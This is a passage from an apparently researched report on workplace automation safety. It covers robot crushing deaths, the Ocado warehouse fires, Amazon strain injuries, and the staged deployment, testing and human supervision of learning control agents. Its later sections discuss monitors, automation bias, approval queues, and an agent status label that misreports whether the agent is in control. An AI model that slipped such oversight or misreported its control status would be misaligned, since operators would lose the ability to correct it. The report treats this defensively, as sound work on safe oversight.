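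Similar deaths have occurred over more than two decades, although the two accounts cited here don't mention AI. *재해사례연구 기계분야*, a Korean accident study, describes a worker who went between two presses in April 2002 to check a sensor after a robot had stopped. The robot suddenly moved and killed him. The study recommends lockout, fences, interlocked gates, and assigning only experienced workers to such checks. In May 2022, a palletising robot at a food factory killed a worker who was inspecting and cleaning it before production, according to the Hong Kong Labour Department's *Crushed by the Robotic Arm of a Palletizer*.

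A study cited by The Independent counted at least 41 deaths caused by robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots caused 83% of them, and many happened during maintenance. These figures provide little evidence about today's large fleets of mobile robots, but maintenance exposes people to both kinds of robot.

Another worker died after an accident in the same Korean county in September 2026, at a food factory owned by a subsidiary of Ottogi. Two workers had entered a robot's work area to check a fault during a test of stacking goods on export pallets, according to Segye Ilbo's *오뚜기 자회사 공장서 40대 근로자 압착사…“조사 적극 협조”*. The first to leave assumed the other had left too and restarted the machine. It crushed the second man, who usually drove a forklift, while he was still arranging products on a pallet, and he died four days later. *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026) reports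 that the labour ministry found nobody had carried out the required lockout and tagging. The reports attribute the restart to a colleague, not an AI agent, so this too was an accident with conventional automation.

Each person who enters locks the machine's switch off with a personal padlock. If two people are inside, the first one out can remove only their own padlock, so the machine stays off until the second person comes out and removes theirs.

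An agent with permission to restart equipment could make the same mistake as the colleague in Goseong. It might find the fault cleared, the gate closed and no tag nearby, and conclude that the area was empty. The agent can report that a machine is ready to restart, but a person should give the command, after checking the area and after everyone has removed their own padlock.

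## Warehouse fires, chemical leaks and strain injuries

A warehouse robot that stops for every person in its path can still contribute to serious harm. Its scanner detects obstacles on the floor, but not a burning battery or a leaking can in the robot's own load. The scanner also has no effect on how many items workers must lift per hour from the shelves that robots deliver.

### The Andover fire, February 2019

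Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its warehouse technology to other retailers, had a robotic warehouse in Andover, southern England. The warehouse stored groceries in two blocks called grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Hundreds of robots drove across the top to fetch the goods. The grids had no aisles because Ocado did not intend people to go inside.

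A fire that started on 5 February 2019 destroyed the Ocado warehouse. The best account of its first hour is Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), because the review team had access to Ocado's camera footage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electrical arc starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the automatic detection system has not picked up as designed. Staff try to put it out themselves |
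| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on. Staff later turn them off for five minutes, find the fire still burning and turn them on again |
| About 02:44 | Staff call the fire service |

The authority gives no clock time for the call but puts it about 30 minutes after staff discovered the fire. That fits 02:44, the time a fire service spokesman gave in a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2019), better than the 02:34 in Insurance Journal (2019). BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* describes an hour's delay in dialling 999, but for half of that hour staff did not know about the fire because the detection system had failed.

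The authority says the fire grew significantly in the five minutes without sprinklers, and calls the shutdown a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to work as designed. BAFSA, a trade body for the sprinkler industry, argues that the sprinklers could otherwise have kept the fire small for many hours. BAFSA has an interest in promoting sprinklers, but the authority's account of the fire's growth is consistent with this claim.

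The authority's second report, *Presentation* (2019), concludes that firefighters could not have prevented a total loss. This conclusion concerns what crews could do after they arrived, given the late call and the sprinkler shutdown, so it does not imply that the building was already lost at 01:41. Crews tried water jets, foam and an ultra-high-pressure lance, and cut holes in the roof to reach the flames.

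On 6 February the fire service said the fire was under control, according to AOL's *Fire at Ocado warehouse brought under control* (2019). It flared up again the same day. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reported that about 100 residents had to leave their homes because a three-tonne ammonia cylinder might explode, and that four firefighters were treated for minor smoke inhalation. The fire service handed the site back to Ocado on 8 February.

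### Were robots still moving?

An unnamed firefighter told The Times that when crews went in, robots were still crossing the grid and got in their way. Ocado maintains that a safety system stopped the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off, according to IFSEC Global, a fire and security trade publication. The fire service said it was unaware of the firefighter's claim, and Ocado made a legal complaint about the article. Neither of the authority's two reports mentions moving robots, so the firefighter is the only source for the claim.

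Even if Ocado is right, the robots stopped only when the alarm sounded. The detection system missed the fire for at least 34 minutes, so robots may well have kept working around it during that time. If the robots' stop signal, the evacuation and the call to the fire service all depend on the same alarm, one missed detection delays all three, which is a common-cause failure. A heat sensor at each charging point, wired to cut the charger's power directly, would be a second way to detect a fire.

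The Andover fire was a failure of conventional automation, and nothing in the investigation suggests that an AI agent was involved. Staff turned off the sprinklers too early, and an agent that judged from a camera that a fire was out could make the same mistake. An agent should therefore have no command that turns sprinklers off, just as it should have none that delays the release of a fire exit.

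### What Ocado changed

Investigators from Ocado, its insurers and the fire service traced the fire to a first-generation charging unit at the edge of the room-temperature grid. The fault set light to the plastic lid of a robot. A Reuters report by Das, in *Electrical Fault Caused Fire At Ocado Distribution Centre*, lists the company's response:

- It removed the plastic lids from its robots, where they had served no practical purpose.
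- It installed extra smoke detectors close to the equipment.
- It planned heat sensors for the room-temperature grid. The chilled grid already had them.

According to the BBC, the heat sensors were also in place by July 2019. Andover was the only Ocado site that used the first-generation chargers.

These measures remove fuel and speed up detection, but they do not address the decisions staff made after 02:15. Ocado may have changed its rules on who can turn off a sprinkler and when to call for help, but its published list includes no such changes. A simple rule would be to call the fire service before trying to fight any fire on the grid and to leave the sprinklers on until a fire officer agrees to stop them.

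### The Erith fire, July 2021

Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, caught fire on 16 July 2021. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) says that the brigade received the call at 12:42 and that around 800 staff had left before firefighters arrived. Fifteen fire engines and about 100 firefighters attended, and no injuries were reported. The brigade had the fire under control by 02:17 the next morning.

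The explanation for the fire comes only from Ocado. The company first said only that the incident appeared to involve equipment on the grid, in a statement printed in Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021). It then told The Independent that a collision between three robots appeared to be the cause. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) stated the collision as fact.

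The day after the fire, the fire brigade reported that the cause was under investigation, which neither supports nor contradicts Ocado's later statement. The brigade does not appear to have made any finding on the cause public.

| | Andover, 2019 | Erith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | By an engineer, 34 minutes after the fire started | No published time |
| Call to the fire service | About 02:44, half an hour after discovery | 12:42 |
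| Sprinklers | Came on, then off for five minutes | Came on, according to Ocado |
| Control | Announced on 6 February, then lost. The incident ended on 8 February | 02:17 the next day |
| Damage | The whole building | Under 1% of the grid, according to Ocado |
| Source for the cause | The company, its insurers and the fire service | The company |

Ocado credits the small loss at Erith to measures to contain fire, many of which followed its 2019 safety review. This is plausible, and the site was operating again by 18 July. But the Erith fire also started in a different building, while hundreds of people were at work, and there is no report that anyone turned off the sprinklers. One fire at each site is too little evidence to tell how much of the difference came from the new equipment and how much from quicker or better decisions.

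The figure of under 1% can also make the fire sound easier to fight than it was. On a grid the size of one of Andover's, 1% would be up to 96 square metres, the floor area of a family flat. The brigade called the fire "deep seated" and needed all afternoon and most of the night to control it, even with the sprinklers working.

Ocado has not explained why the robots collided. A robot could have miscalculated its position or got stuck on its track, or the fleet-management software could have sent two robots to the same place. Only the last would be a routing error, and even then the software might not use AI. Without evidence that an AI agent issued a command, the Erith fire should be classed as a failure of conventional automation.

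The Erith fire also shows a drawback of keeping people off a grid. Excluding them prevents crushing injuries, but it can make a collision between robots seem to risk only equipment damage. If a collision can start a fire, the reservation system that keeps robots apart also protects the 800 people elsewhere in the building. It should get the same scrutiny as other safety equipment, and engineers should investigate near misses between robots.

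### Bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse, December 2018

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent burst at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures, quotes an account of the official investigation, which found that "an automated machine accidentally punctured" the 9-ounce (255-gram) can and released concentrated capsaicin, the main ingredient of pepper spray. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and another 30 received treatment at the scene.

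The study relies on quotations from earlier accounts and does not name the machine's maker. Some of the quotations describe the machine as a robot, but not what kind it was or whether it dropped, squeezed or drove over the can. There is evidence that a machine played a part in the accident, but not that an AI agent made a decision, so this was also conventional automation.

A robot that stops for people does not protect them from such a leak, because the irritant spreads far beyond the robot's detection field. A better precaution is to mark pressurised and irritant products in the stock records, so that the fleet manager can keep them in closed containers and away from machines that grip or drop items. The ventilation also needs a preset response, because an agent that recirculates indoor air to save energy could otherwise spread the irritant to people far from the can.

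### What robots do to injury rates

Fires and leaks are rare, while sprains and strains happen in warehouses every day. US warehouses record 5.5 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 employees, compared with 2.7 across private industry, according to Department of Labor figures in Occupational Health & Safety (2026).

Robots could raise or lower this rate. They take over long walks and some heavy lifting, but the workers who remain may repeat a smaller set of movements much faster. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, tested both possibilities using yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work. Non-severe injuries, such as many strains, often led to lighter duties but no missed days.

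Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than conventional warehouses. At these rates of change, total injuries fall only if severe injuries are more than about 1.9 times as common as non-severe ones to begin with. For example, a conventional warehouse with six severe and two non-severe injuries per 100 workers would go from 8 injuries to 7.1, while one with four of each would go from 8 to 9.5.

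To find out whether pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues looked at busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. They used a triple comparison, which works as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. In robotic warehouses, strains rise by 30 in a busy period and other injuries, such as cuts, rise by 10. The extra rise in strains is 20.
2. In conventional warehouses, strains rise by 15 and other injuries by 10. The extra rise is 5.
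3. The difference between the two, 15, is the additional effect of busy periods on strains in robotic warehouses.

This removes the effect of anything that raises all injuries equally, such as inexperienced temporary staff. Burtch and colleagues found that strains and sprains rose more in robotic warehouses at busy times, and concluded that the faster pace explains at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries.

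The team also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), people who worked with robots said the job was less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast. They also described repetitive work that left them burnt out or inattentive. People who post about their jobs may not be typical, but these accounts fit the injury figures.

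Amazon chose which sites received robots, so the study's robotic and conventional warehouses may also differ in age, size or the goods they handle. The records cover one company and end in 2020. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends on how the site manages it. If robotic warehouses had more light work to offer, a worker with a bad back might stay on the job there but go home from a conventional warehouse. This would lower the severe rate and raise the non-severe rate at robotic warehouses without any change in safety. The increase in strains at busy times is harder to explain this way.

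Injury records are also incomplete. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports that more than two-thirds of surveyed US Amazon warehouse workers had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job. Anyone who did so without reporting an injury would be missing from the company's injury figures.

### Conflicting figures and Amazon's reply

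The fall in severe injuries contradicts earlier findings. Engadget reported that Reveal, an American investigative news organisation, had found serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. According to OnLabor, a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at other Amazon sites.

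Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. Burtch and colleagues classify an injury that puts someone on light duty as non-severe. If Reveal and the unions counted such injuries as serious, a large rise in them could outweigh a fall in injuries that kept people at home. According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), Amazon disputed Reveal's category and said that the recovery time it grants had inflated the numbers. Tech Brew also noted that Reveal's result was only a correlation.

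Amazon's own comparison reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites, both of injuries that led to lost time and of all injuries that employers must record. The lower lost-time rate agrees with Burtch and colleagues. The lower overall rate could mean that the mix of injuries favours robotic sites or that conditions have improved since 2020, but a simple comparison of company averages can't show which explanation is right.

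The most detailed official criticism is the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), by the majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon. It found that the company recorded 30% more injuries in 2023 than the warehouse industry average, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024). The report's most useful evidence on the pace of work comes from two internal Amazon studies.

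Amazon's Project Soteria, which began in 2020, found a connection between workers' speed and injuries. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reported that state workplace regulators in Washington had found something similar. Soteria also examined two temporary pandemic policies: more time off, and a pause in disciplining workers who missed speed targets. It found that both policies reduced the risk of injury, and it recommended keeping them. Amazon's leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to documents described in Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations*.

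Project Elderwand, from about 2021, studied workers who pick items from shelf units that robots bring to them. The more items they picked in a shift, the more likely they were to injure their backs, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards*. This finding is more relevant to the question than the overall injury rate because it compares different amounts of the same robot-fed work.

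Amazon calls the Soteria paper outdated, inaccurate and analytically unsound, and says it never used the paper. In its defence, the company cites a ruling by a judge in Washington state who had considered the paper in a dispute over Amazon's pace of work. Amazon also says the Senate report is selective in its facts.

Amazon's objections weaken the claim that its warehouses are unusually dangerous more than the claim that pace contributes to strain. Injury rates can differ between companies because of record-keeping or the goods they handle. Research by Burtch and colleagues and by Amazon's own researchers supports the link between pace and strain, and lifting four times as often probably has some effect on workers' backs.

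### How safe robots can set a harmful pace

In a conventional warehouse, a worker walks along the shelves and picks about 100 items an hour. Where robots bring the shelves to the worker, Amazon has expected up to 400 an hour, according to Reveal's figures in Carrier Management. Suppose each pick takes seven seconds of reaching, gripping and lifting. At 100 picks an hour, a worker has 36 seconds per item and spends 29 of them walking or searching, which rests the arms and back. At 400, the worker has nine seconds per item, which leaves two for rest. The share of the hour spent reaching, gripping and lifting rises from 19% to 78%.

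The shelf units are also 77 to 86 inches (about 2.0 to 2.2 metres) tall, according to the National Safety Council, an American safety charity. Workers have to reach above their heads for some items and down near the floor for others, and a fast pace means more of these awkward reaches per hour.

Workers can develop strain injuries even when every robot obeys its speed limit, keeps to its reserved floor area and stops at the right distance. Scanners and bumpers don't measure a worker's fatigue, and the injury may appear weeks after the shifts that caused it. A site that counts only collisions and lost workdays could conclude that its robots had made the work safer while strain injuries were rising.

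Amazon also uses software to enforce the pace of work in its warehouses. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), workers have to meet preset productivity targets, and the company uses data from each worker's handheld device to check whether they do. These targets are conventional management rules applied by conventional software, and the studies do not attribute any injury to an AI agent that chose the pace.

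An agent that set the pace of work could increase workers' risk of strain injuries without breaking any limit written for the robots. If its goal were to keep robots from queueing, it would treat a worker's pause as a delay and send the next shelf to someone faster. If it also reset targets based on recent performance, a team that hurried through one busy week would face a higher target the next. There is no published case of either, but both would follow from the ordinary goal of moving more goods.

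The remedy is to set limits that account for the physical strain on the worker. A constraint filter could cap each person's picks per hour and per shift, and space out picks of heavy items and of items on the highest and lowest shelves. With a cap of 250 picks an hour, the worker in the example would have about 14 seconds per item, which leaves about seven seconds of rest after each seven-second lift instead of two.

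The right cap is hard to choose. Elderwand examines how often a worker can repeat a movement without extra risk, but the answer will differ between a person of 25 and one of 60. A cap also limits only what the software demands and doesn't ensure that workers avoid injury, so a site should still count strains, transfers to light duty and missed days, and compare them with the number of picks. Workers also need to be able to slow down without a penalty, because they can feel pain long before it appears in any record.

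## Testing, staged authority and human supervision

Frost switches, door releases and caps on picking rates limit the harm a bad decision can do. An operator also needs to know how often an agent makes bad decisions, and the safest way to find out is to hand over control in stages.

| Stage | What the agent controls | What the operator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer model of the plant | How the agent handles rare or dangerous conditions | Anything missing from the model |
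| Replay of past data | Nothing | What it would have proposed on real days | How the plant would have responded |
| Shadow mode, beside the existing controller | Nothing | Whether it copes with live sensors, delays and outages | The effects of its commands |
| Advice only | Nothing, unless a person agrees | Whether experienced staff find its proposals sensible | What happens when nobody screens them |
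| Limited control | A few units, or a narrow range | Effects on equipment and people | Rare failures, and seasons outside the trial |
| Wider control | More units, hours or range | Effects that build up over seasons and sites | Failures too rare to appear in the hours so far |

Few agents reach the later steps in this list. Wang and Hong, as cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, reviewed studies of building controllers that learn by trial and error and found that only 11% had reached real buildings. There is even less evidence from homes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) found only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests in residential buildings.

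### What simulation and replay can miss

A simulator can expose an agent to a failed pump or a record heat wave without endangering anyone. NIST warns that its simulator does not capture all the changing and random behaviour of real equipment, so it moves the most promising control methods to a laboratory with real chillers, thermal storage and air distribution, where engineers can repeat a test under the same conditions.

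A simulator built from a building's records can get cause and effect backwards. An ordinary controller opens the cooling valve when a room is hot, so the records contain many hot rooms with open valves. A simulator that learns this pattern may treat the open valve as the cause of the heat. Ali and colleagues found a related fault in the first simulator for their hotel controller. On 26 of 45 air-conditioning units, opening the valve in the simulator lowered energy use, although the two rose together in the real records. An agent trained in that simulator could have learned to open valves to save energy. The team corrected the fault and later dropped the simulator, training on recorded data instead.

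Simulated and real results are also hard to compare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a study by Silvestri and colleagues that tested an agent in both settings. In simulation, the agent held temperatures as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. A rule-based controller is easier to beat than an ideal predictive one, so the two results do not show whether the simulator was too pessimistic.

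In a replay, software feeds the agent readings from past days and records the commands it would have sent. Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of readings in only two and a half days, and saw an early version of their learning method drift 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's valve positions. But the recorded readings don't change in response to the agent's commands. If a valve was 40% open at three o'clock and the agent proposes 70%, the next reading still comes from a room cooled with the valve at 40%. Warehouse records have the same limit, because they don't show where queues would form if the robots took new routes.

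### Running beside the existing controller

Because shadow mode uses live readings, the hotel controller's trial quickly revealed problems that did not appear in the records. The exported data showed the fans in the small room units as always on, but they were off in 23% of live cycles. The agent's valve commands for these units also swung between extremes. The team could not judge energy use because a meter was faulty.

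*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) proposes an automatic rule under which an agent takes over from the existing controller wherever the agent's estimated long-term result is better. The rule worked in a test where an agent had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. In a building, the decision to hand over control needs a check from outside the agent, because a model that underestimates the harm of a command will also overestimate the benefit of taking over.

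In Ali and colleagues' system, a unit can move from shadow to active mode after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it returns to shadow mode automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. An operator can also move it to active mode, and commands reach the equipment only if a separate register lists the unit as live. These thresholds are loose, because five hours covers only 60 decisions and less than a full day, and a unit could break its limits more than half the time and stay active. That might be tolerable if the violations cause slight discomfort, but not if they risk frost or occur in a medicine store. A more cautious rule would require several weeks in shadow mode, including some difficult weather, and would return the unit to shadow mode after the first serious violation.

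### Gaining control and losing it

An agent's decisions start to affect people during limited control. In the month-long trial that Mulayim and colleagues ran in an occupied house, the occupants reported discomfort three times while the learning agent was in control, once soon after it started and twice midway through. The paper also cites a trial in a commercial building where controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the control method.

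In its trial, BCOOLER could lose control of the plant more easily than it could regain it. Its commands had no effect until an operator at the building management system flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or produced no command. Either Luo and colleagues or Trane could also turn it off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

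Some events should send an agent back a stage even if it has done nothing wrong. The responses below are suggestions.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks a serious limit | The fallback controller takes over, and the agent stays in shadow mode until someone finds the cause |
| A new model version arrives | The new version goes through replay and model tests, then shadow mode |
| Engineers replace a chiller or recalibrate sensors | Shadow mode, until predictions match the readings again |
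| The filter rejects far more commands than usual | Advice only, while engineers investigate |
| The first winter or heat wave begins | A narrower range of permitted settings |
| A tenant turns an office into a clinic | A new review of the limits, then shadow mode |

### BCOOLER's model tests

Good prediction scores can make a useless model look ready for deployment, as they did with BCOOLER's early neural networks, whose predictions ignored the control commands. Suppose a plant has held its chilled water at 42°F (5.6°C) for a year, so its energy use has varied only with weather and occupancy. A model that uses only those two inputs predicts 400 kW for one afternoon, and the meter reads 402. But the model would also predict 400 kW with the water at 50°F (10°C), so an agent cannot use it to choose a setpoint.

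In one test of the kind that exposed this fault, Luo and colleagues took a moment when the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F and asked the model how energy use would change if the setpoint were 0.5°F higher or lower, with all other inputs the same. They compared its answers with the changes they expected. Colder water normally takes more energy to produce, so the test might look like this (the numbers are invented):

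| Setpoint | Expected change | Model that ignores the setpoint | Model that has learned its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.5°F | +4 kW | 0 kW | +3.5 kW |
| 42.5°F | −4 kW | 0 kW | −3.5 kW |

Both models might score equally well on last year's data, but the first is wrong by 4 kW in each row and the second by 0.5 kW.

The right answer to a test can depend on operating conditions. In the plant's records, two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed about 700 kW of cooling, but less when it needed about 2,800 kW. A model that had wrongly learned that fewer chillers always save energy would pass if it were tested only at the lower load. The team worked out a few dozen such relationships from engineers' knowledge and past data, then used them to generate many tests.

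To compare models, the team combined the tests into one score. For each relationship, they averaged the gap between predicted and expected changes and divided it by a typical size, which put kilowatts and degrees on the same scale, and then averaged the results across all the relationships. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Some changes that improved the score made the ordinary prediction error worse, but the team accepted this because the agent needed accurate predictions of what its own commands would do.

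An average error can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model has an error of 0.1 on 29 relationships and 2.0 on the thirtieth. Its average error is 0.16, which is lower than that of a model with an error of 0.2 on all 30. Each relationship therefore needs its own error limit. The tests also cover only effects that engineers thought of. They change one command at a time, while a real decision may change several at once.

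### How many hours a trial needs

Good model tests do not show how often the whole system will fail. If dangerous failures occur at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n

Zhan and colleagues reported 2,000 hours without a violation. By this rule, that result is compatible with one violation every 667 hours, or about every four weeks. Supporting claims about rarer failures requires far longer tests.

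| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One installation | 100 installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| One per million hours | 3,000,000 | About 340 years | 3.4 years |

A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The final column is also too optimistic, because a test of a hundred buildings for 30 hours each would not cover a winter, a holiday or a worn-out pump. Hours from different buildings can be added together only if the buildings run the same software in similar conditions and someone would notice every failure.

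Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Fast simulation can supply the test hours needed, but not all of the confidence. The hotel replay simulated 24 days per day. At that speed, one computer would take about 14 years to simulate 340 years, and 14 computers would take about one year. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the check that decides whether each run passed. For example, a simulator that doesn't model frost can't reveal anything about a frozen coil, even over a million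 simulated nights.

A clean record also says surprisingly little about the near future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that, for an observer who starts with no other knowledge, the chance of another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is therefore 50%. An operator could use this to decide how quickly to expand. The chance of another clean week in the same building is 86%. If the operator extends the agent to 100 similar buildings, one week amounts to 16,800 hours of operation, and the chance of a clean week across all of them falls to 6%. These figures are pessimistic because engineers usually know something about the agent beforehand, but they show why a jump from one building to 100 is risky. *The Impact of Operational-Data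 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar idea for cars, "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious forecast from the safe operation so far.

### Why a safety case rests on independent safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. No practical trial can show that a learned agent almost never sends a dangerous command, so the argument must also rely on other devices.

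In the earlier cut-out example, an agent sent one hazardous command every 1,000 hours and an independent cut-out missed one in 1,000 of those commands, so an accident happened once in a million hours. A trial of 3,000 hours (about four months) without a hazardous command could support the figure for the agent, and test records could support the figure for the cut-out. Because the trial only has to estimate how often the agent sends hazardous commands, supporting the combined accident rate takes months of evidence instead of centuries. The combined confidence is a little lower than 95%, because either bound could be wrong.

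*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a more careful version for a complex main system with a very simple backup. The chance of a dangerous failure is at most

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where C is the chance that one cause defeats both, P_A is the chance that the main system fails dangerously, and P_B is the chance that the backup contains any design fault at all. Engineers may be able to inspect a simple backup thoroughly enough to argue that it has none, which would be hopeless for a large neural network. In the chapter's example, P_A and P_B are each one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, and C accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

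C comes from the lowest figure that Britain's nuclear industry allows anyone to claim. A building owner would struggle to justify a figure that low, since a single misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both systems. Bishop, a software-reliability researcher at City University in London, likewise argues that testing alone gives too weak a bound for critical software. He proposes accounting for outside measures that prevent an accident after the software fails, and for repairs made after failures are discovered.

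### When an update voids the evidence

Hours of safe operation are evidence only for the software version and kind of environment in which they were recorded. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's method works through an example from the guidance in IEC 61508, an international functional-safety standard. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours with 99% confidence takes nearly 500,000 failure-free hours, and an update during that time restarts the count. A small change to software can greatly change its behaviour, so engineers cannot simply assume that the new version is about as safe as the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that evidence from earlier versions will probably not carry over to learned components, because engineers cannot explain well enough how those components work.

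This rule makes it very hard to show that an agent is reliable if it keeps learning. BCOOLER retrained every day, so each version ran for at most 24 hours. A day without failures rules out only failure rates above one every eight hours.

The rule may be too strict for a model that has gained one day of data on top of several months. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a statistical method for partly counting earlier evidence when a car gets new software or moves to a new environment. The method requires a justified assumption about how the old and new failure rates are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that existing standards do not specify how much weight such earlier judgements deserve.

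A practical compromise for a building is to test every new version the same way and keep the last good one. Ali and colleagues score each night's new model on past Sundays held out of its training, and operators can restore an earlier model by copying back a file. Sundays alone are a narrow test because a hotel may be busier on other days. A better test set would include weekdays, a heat wave and a day with a faulty sensor.

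Evidence that a frost thermostat works is still valid after the agent is updated, provided nobody has changed the thermostat or its settings. But the update may change how often the thermostat has to act, so the operator should count those occasions again.

### Approving 288 decisions a day

Requiring a person to approve every command creates a heavy workload. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and checking them at one minute each takes 4 hours and 48 minutes. If each decision has 12 settings, as BCOOLER's did, the person must check 3,456 values a day. With ten such buildings, a new decision arrives every 30 seconds on average, day and night.

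Google gave its AI system direct control of data-centre cooling because operators found its recommendations too much work to carry out. Gamble and Gao report that the system had still taught operators to spread the cooling load across more equipment. After the change, people no longer routinely checked each command. Google's experience suggests that a plan to have people approve every command may not last, so an operator should decide early which commands need human approval.

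Long runs of good proposals also make approval less reliable. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about every three and a half days, after hundreds that deserved approval. Psychologists call over-reliance on automated advice "automation bias". It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradict it.

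More alarms may not help an operator stop harmful commands. Suppose an agent proposes about 300 safe commands a day, and a monitor catches nearly every harmful one but also raises an alarm for 2% of the safe ones. That produces about six false alarms a day, or 20 for each real one. After a month, the operator has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt the operator less often but miss more harmful commands.

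If only 1% of decisions need approval, the operator sees about three a day and has time to look at the plant. These are sensible candidates:

- commands outside the range that the agent has already used safely
- starting or stopping equipment that takes a long time to recover
- any change to the agent's own limits, permissions or software
- commands that affect patients, medicines or people working near robots
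- large combined changes, such as new setpoints for a whole building

The system also needs a rule for proposals that nobody answers. If a proposal takes effect after ten minutes without a response, it gets less scrutiny at night than at noon. It is safer to let the proposal expire and keep the plant running on settings already known to be safe, or under the fallback controller.

An operator can measure how well reviewers catch harmful proposals by occasionally adding one to the approval queue, with software that blocks it from reaching the plant. By the same 3/n rule, reviewers who catch all 30 test proposals could still miss up to about 10% of harmful ones. They may also try harder if they know they are being tested.

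### What to log, and how to practise taking over

For each decision, the log should include:

- the time, the sensor readings and the version of the model and limits
- the command the agent proposed, and whether the filter passed, changed or rejected it
- the command the equipment received, and what the equipment then did
- which controller was in charge
- who approved or overrode the command, how long they took and why

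A five-minute cycle creates about 105,000 such records a year, which a modern computer can easily store. The log should not rely on an agent's own status label. In tests, Ali and colleagues found that 78 of 104 units were labelled active while the software was withholding their commands. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an operator would believe that an agent was only watching the plant while it was controlling it.

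Their system also writes every abnormal event to an error file, so an empty file is meant to indicate that there were no errors. But the file could also be empty because the logging program has crashed. A routine entry every few minutes would distinguish the two cases.

People lose practice when an agent does their work, so operators should regularly run the plant without it. The first drill can be on a mild weekday, with an experienced engineer present. The operator switches off the agent, confirms that the fallback controller has taken over, and changes one setpoint by hand. Later drills can add a lost network connection, a sensor that reads three degrees too low, or an agent that keeps sending plausible but wrong commands. The last is the hardest because no alarm prompts the operator to take over. In a warehouse, operators might stop the robots in one aisle, account for each of them, and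 restart them without the fleet manager's map.

Staff should time each drill from the first sign of trouble until the plant is stable, and compare that with the time available. In the earlier server-room example, the backup cooling had to start within 18 minutes. If an on-call engineer needs 12 minutes to reach a screen and another eight to find the fault and start the backup, the room will overheat. More practice might save a few minutes, but that room needs an automatic trigger for the backup cooling.

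## Laws, standards and who answers for harm

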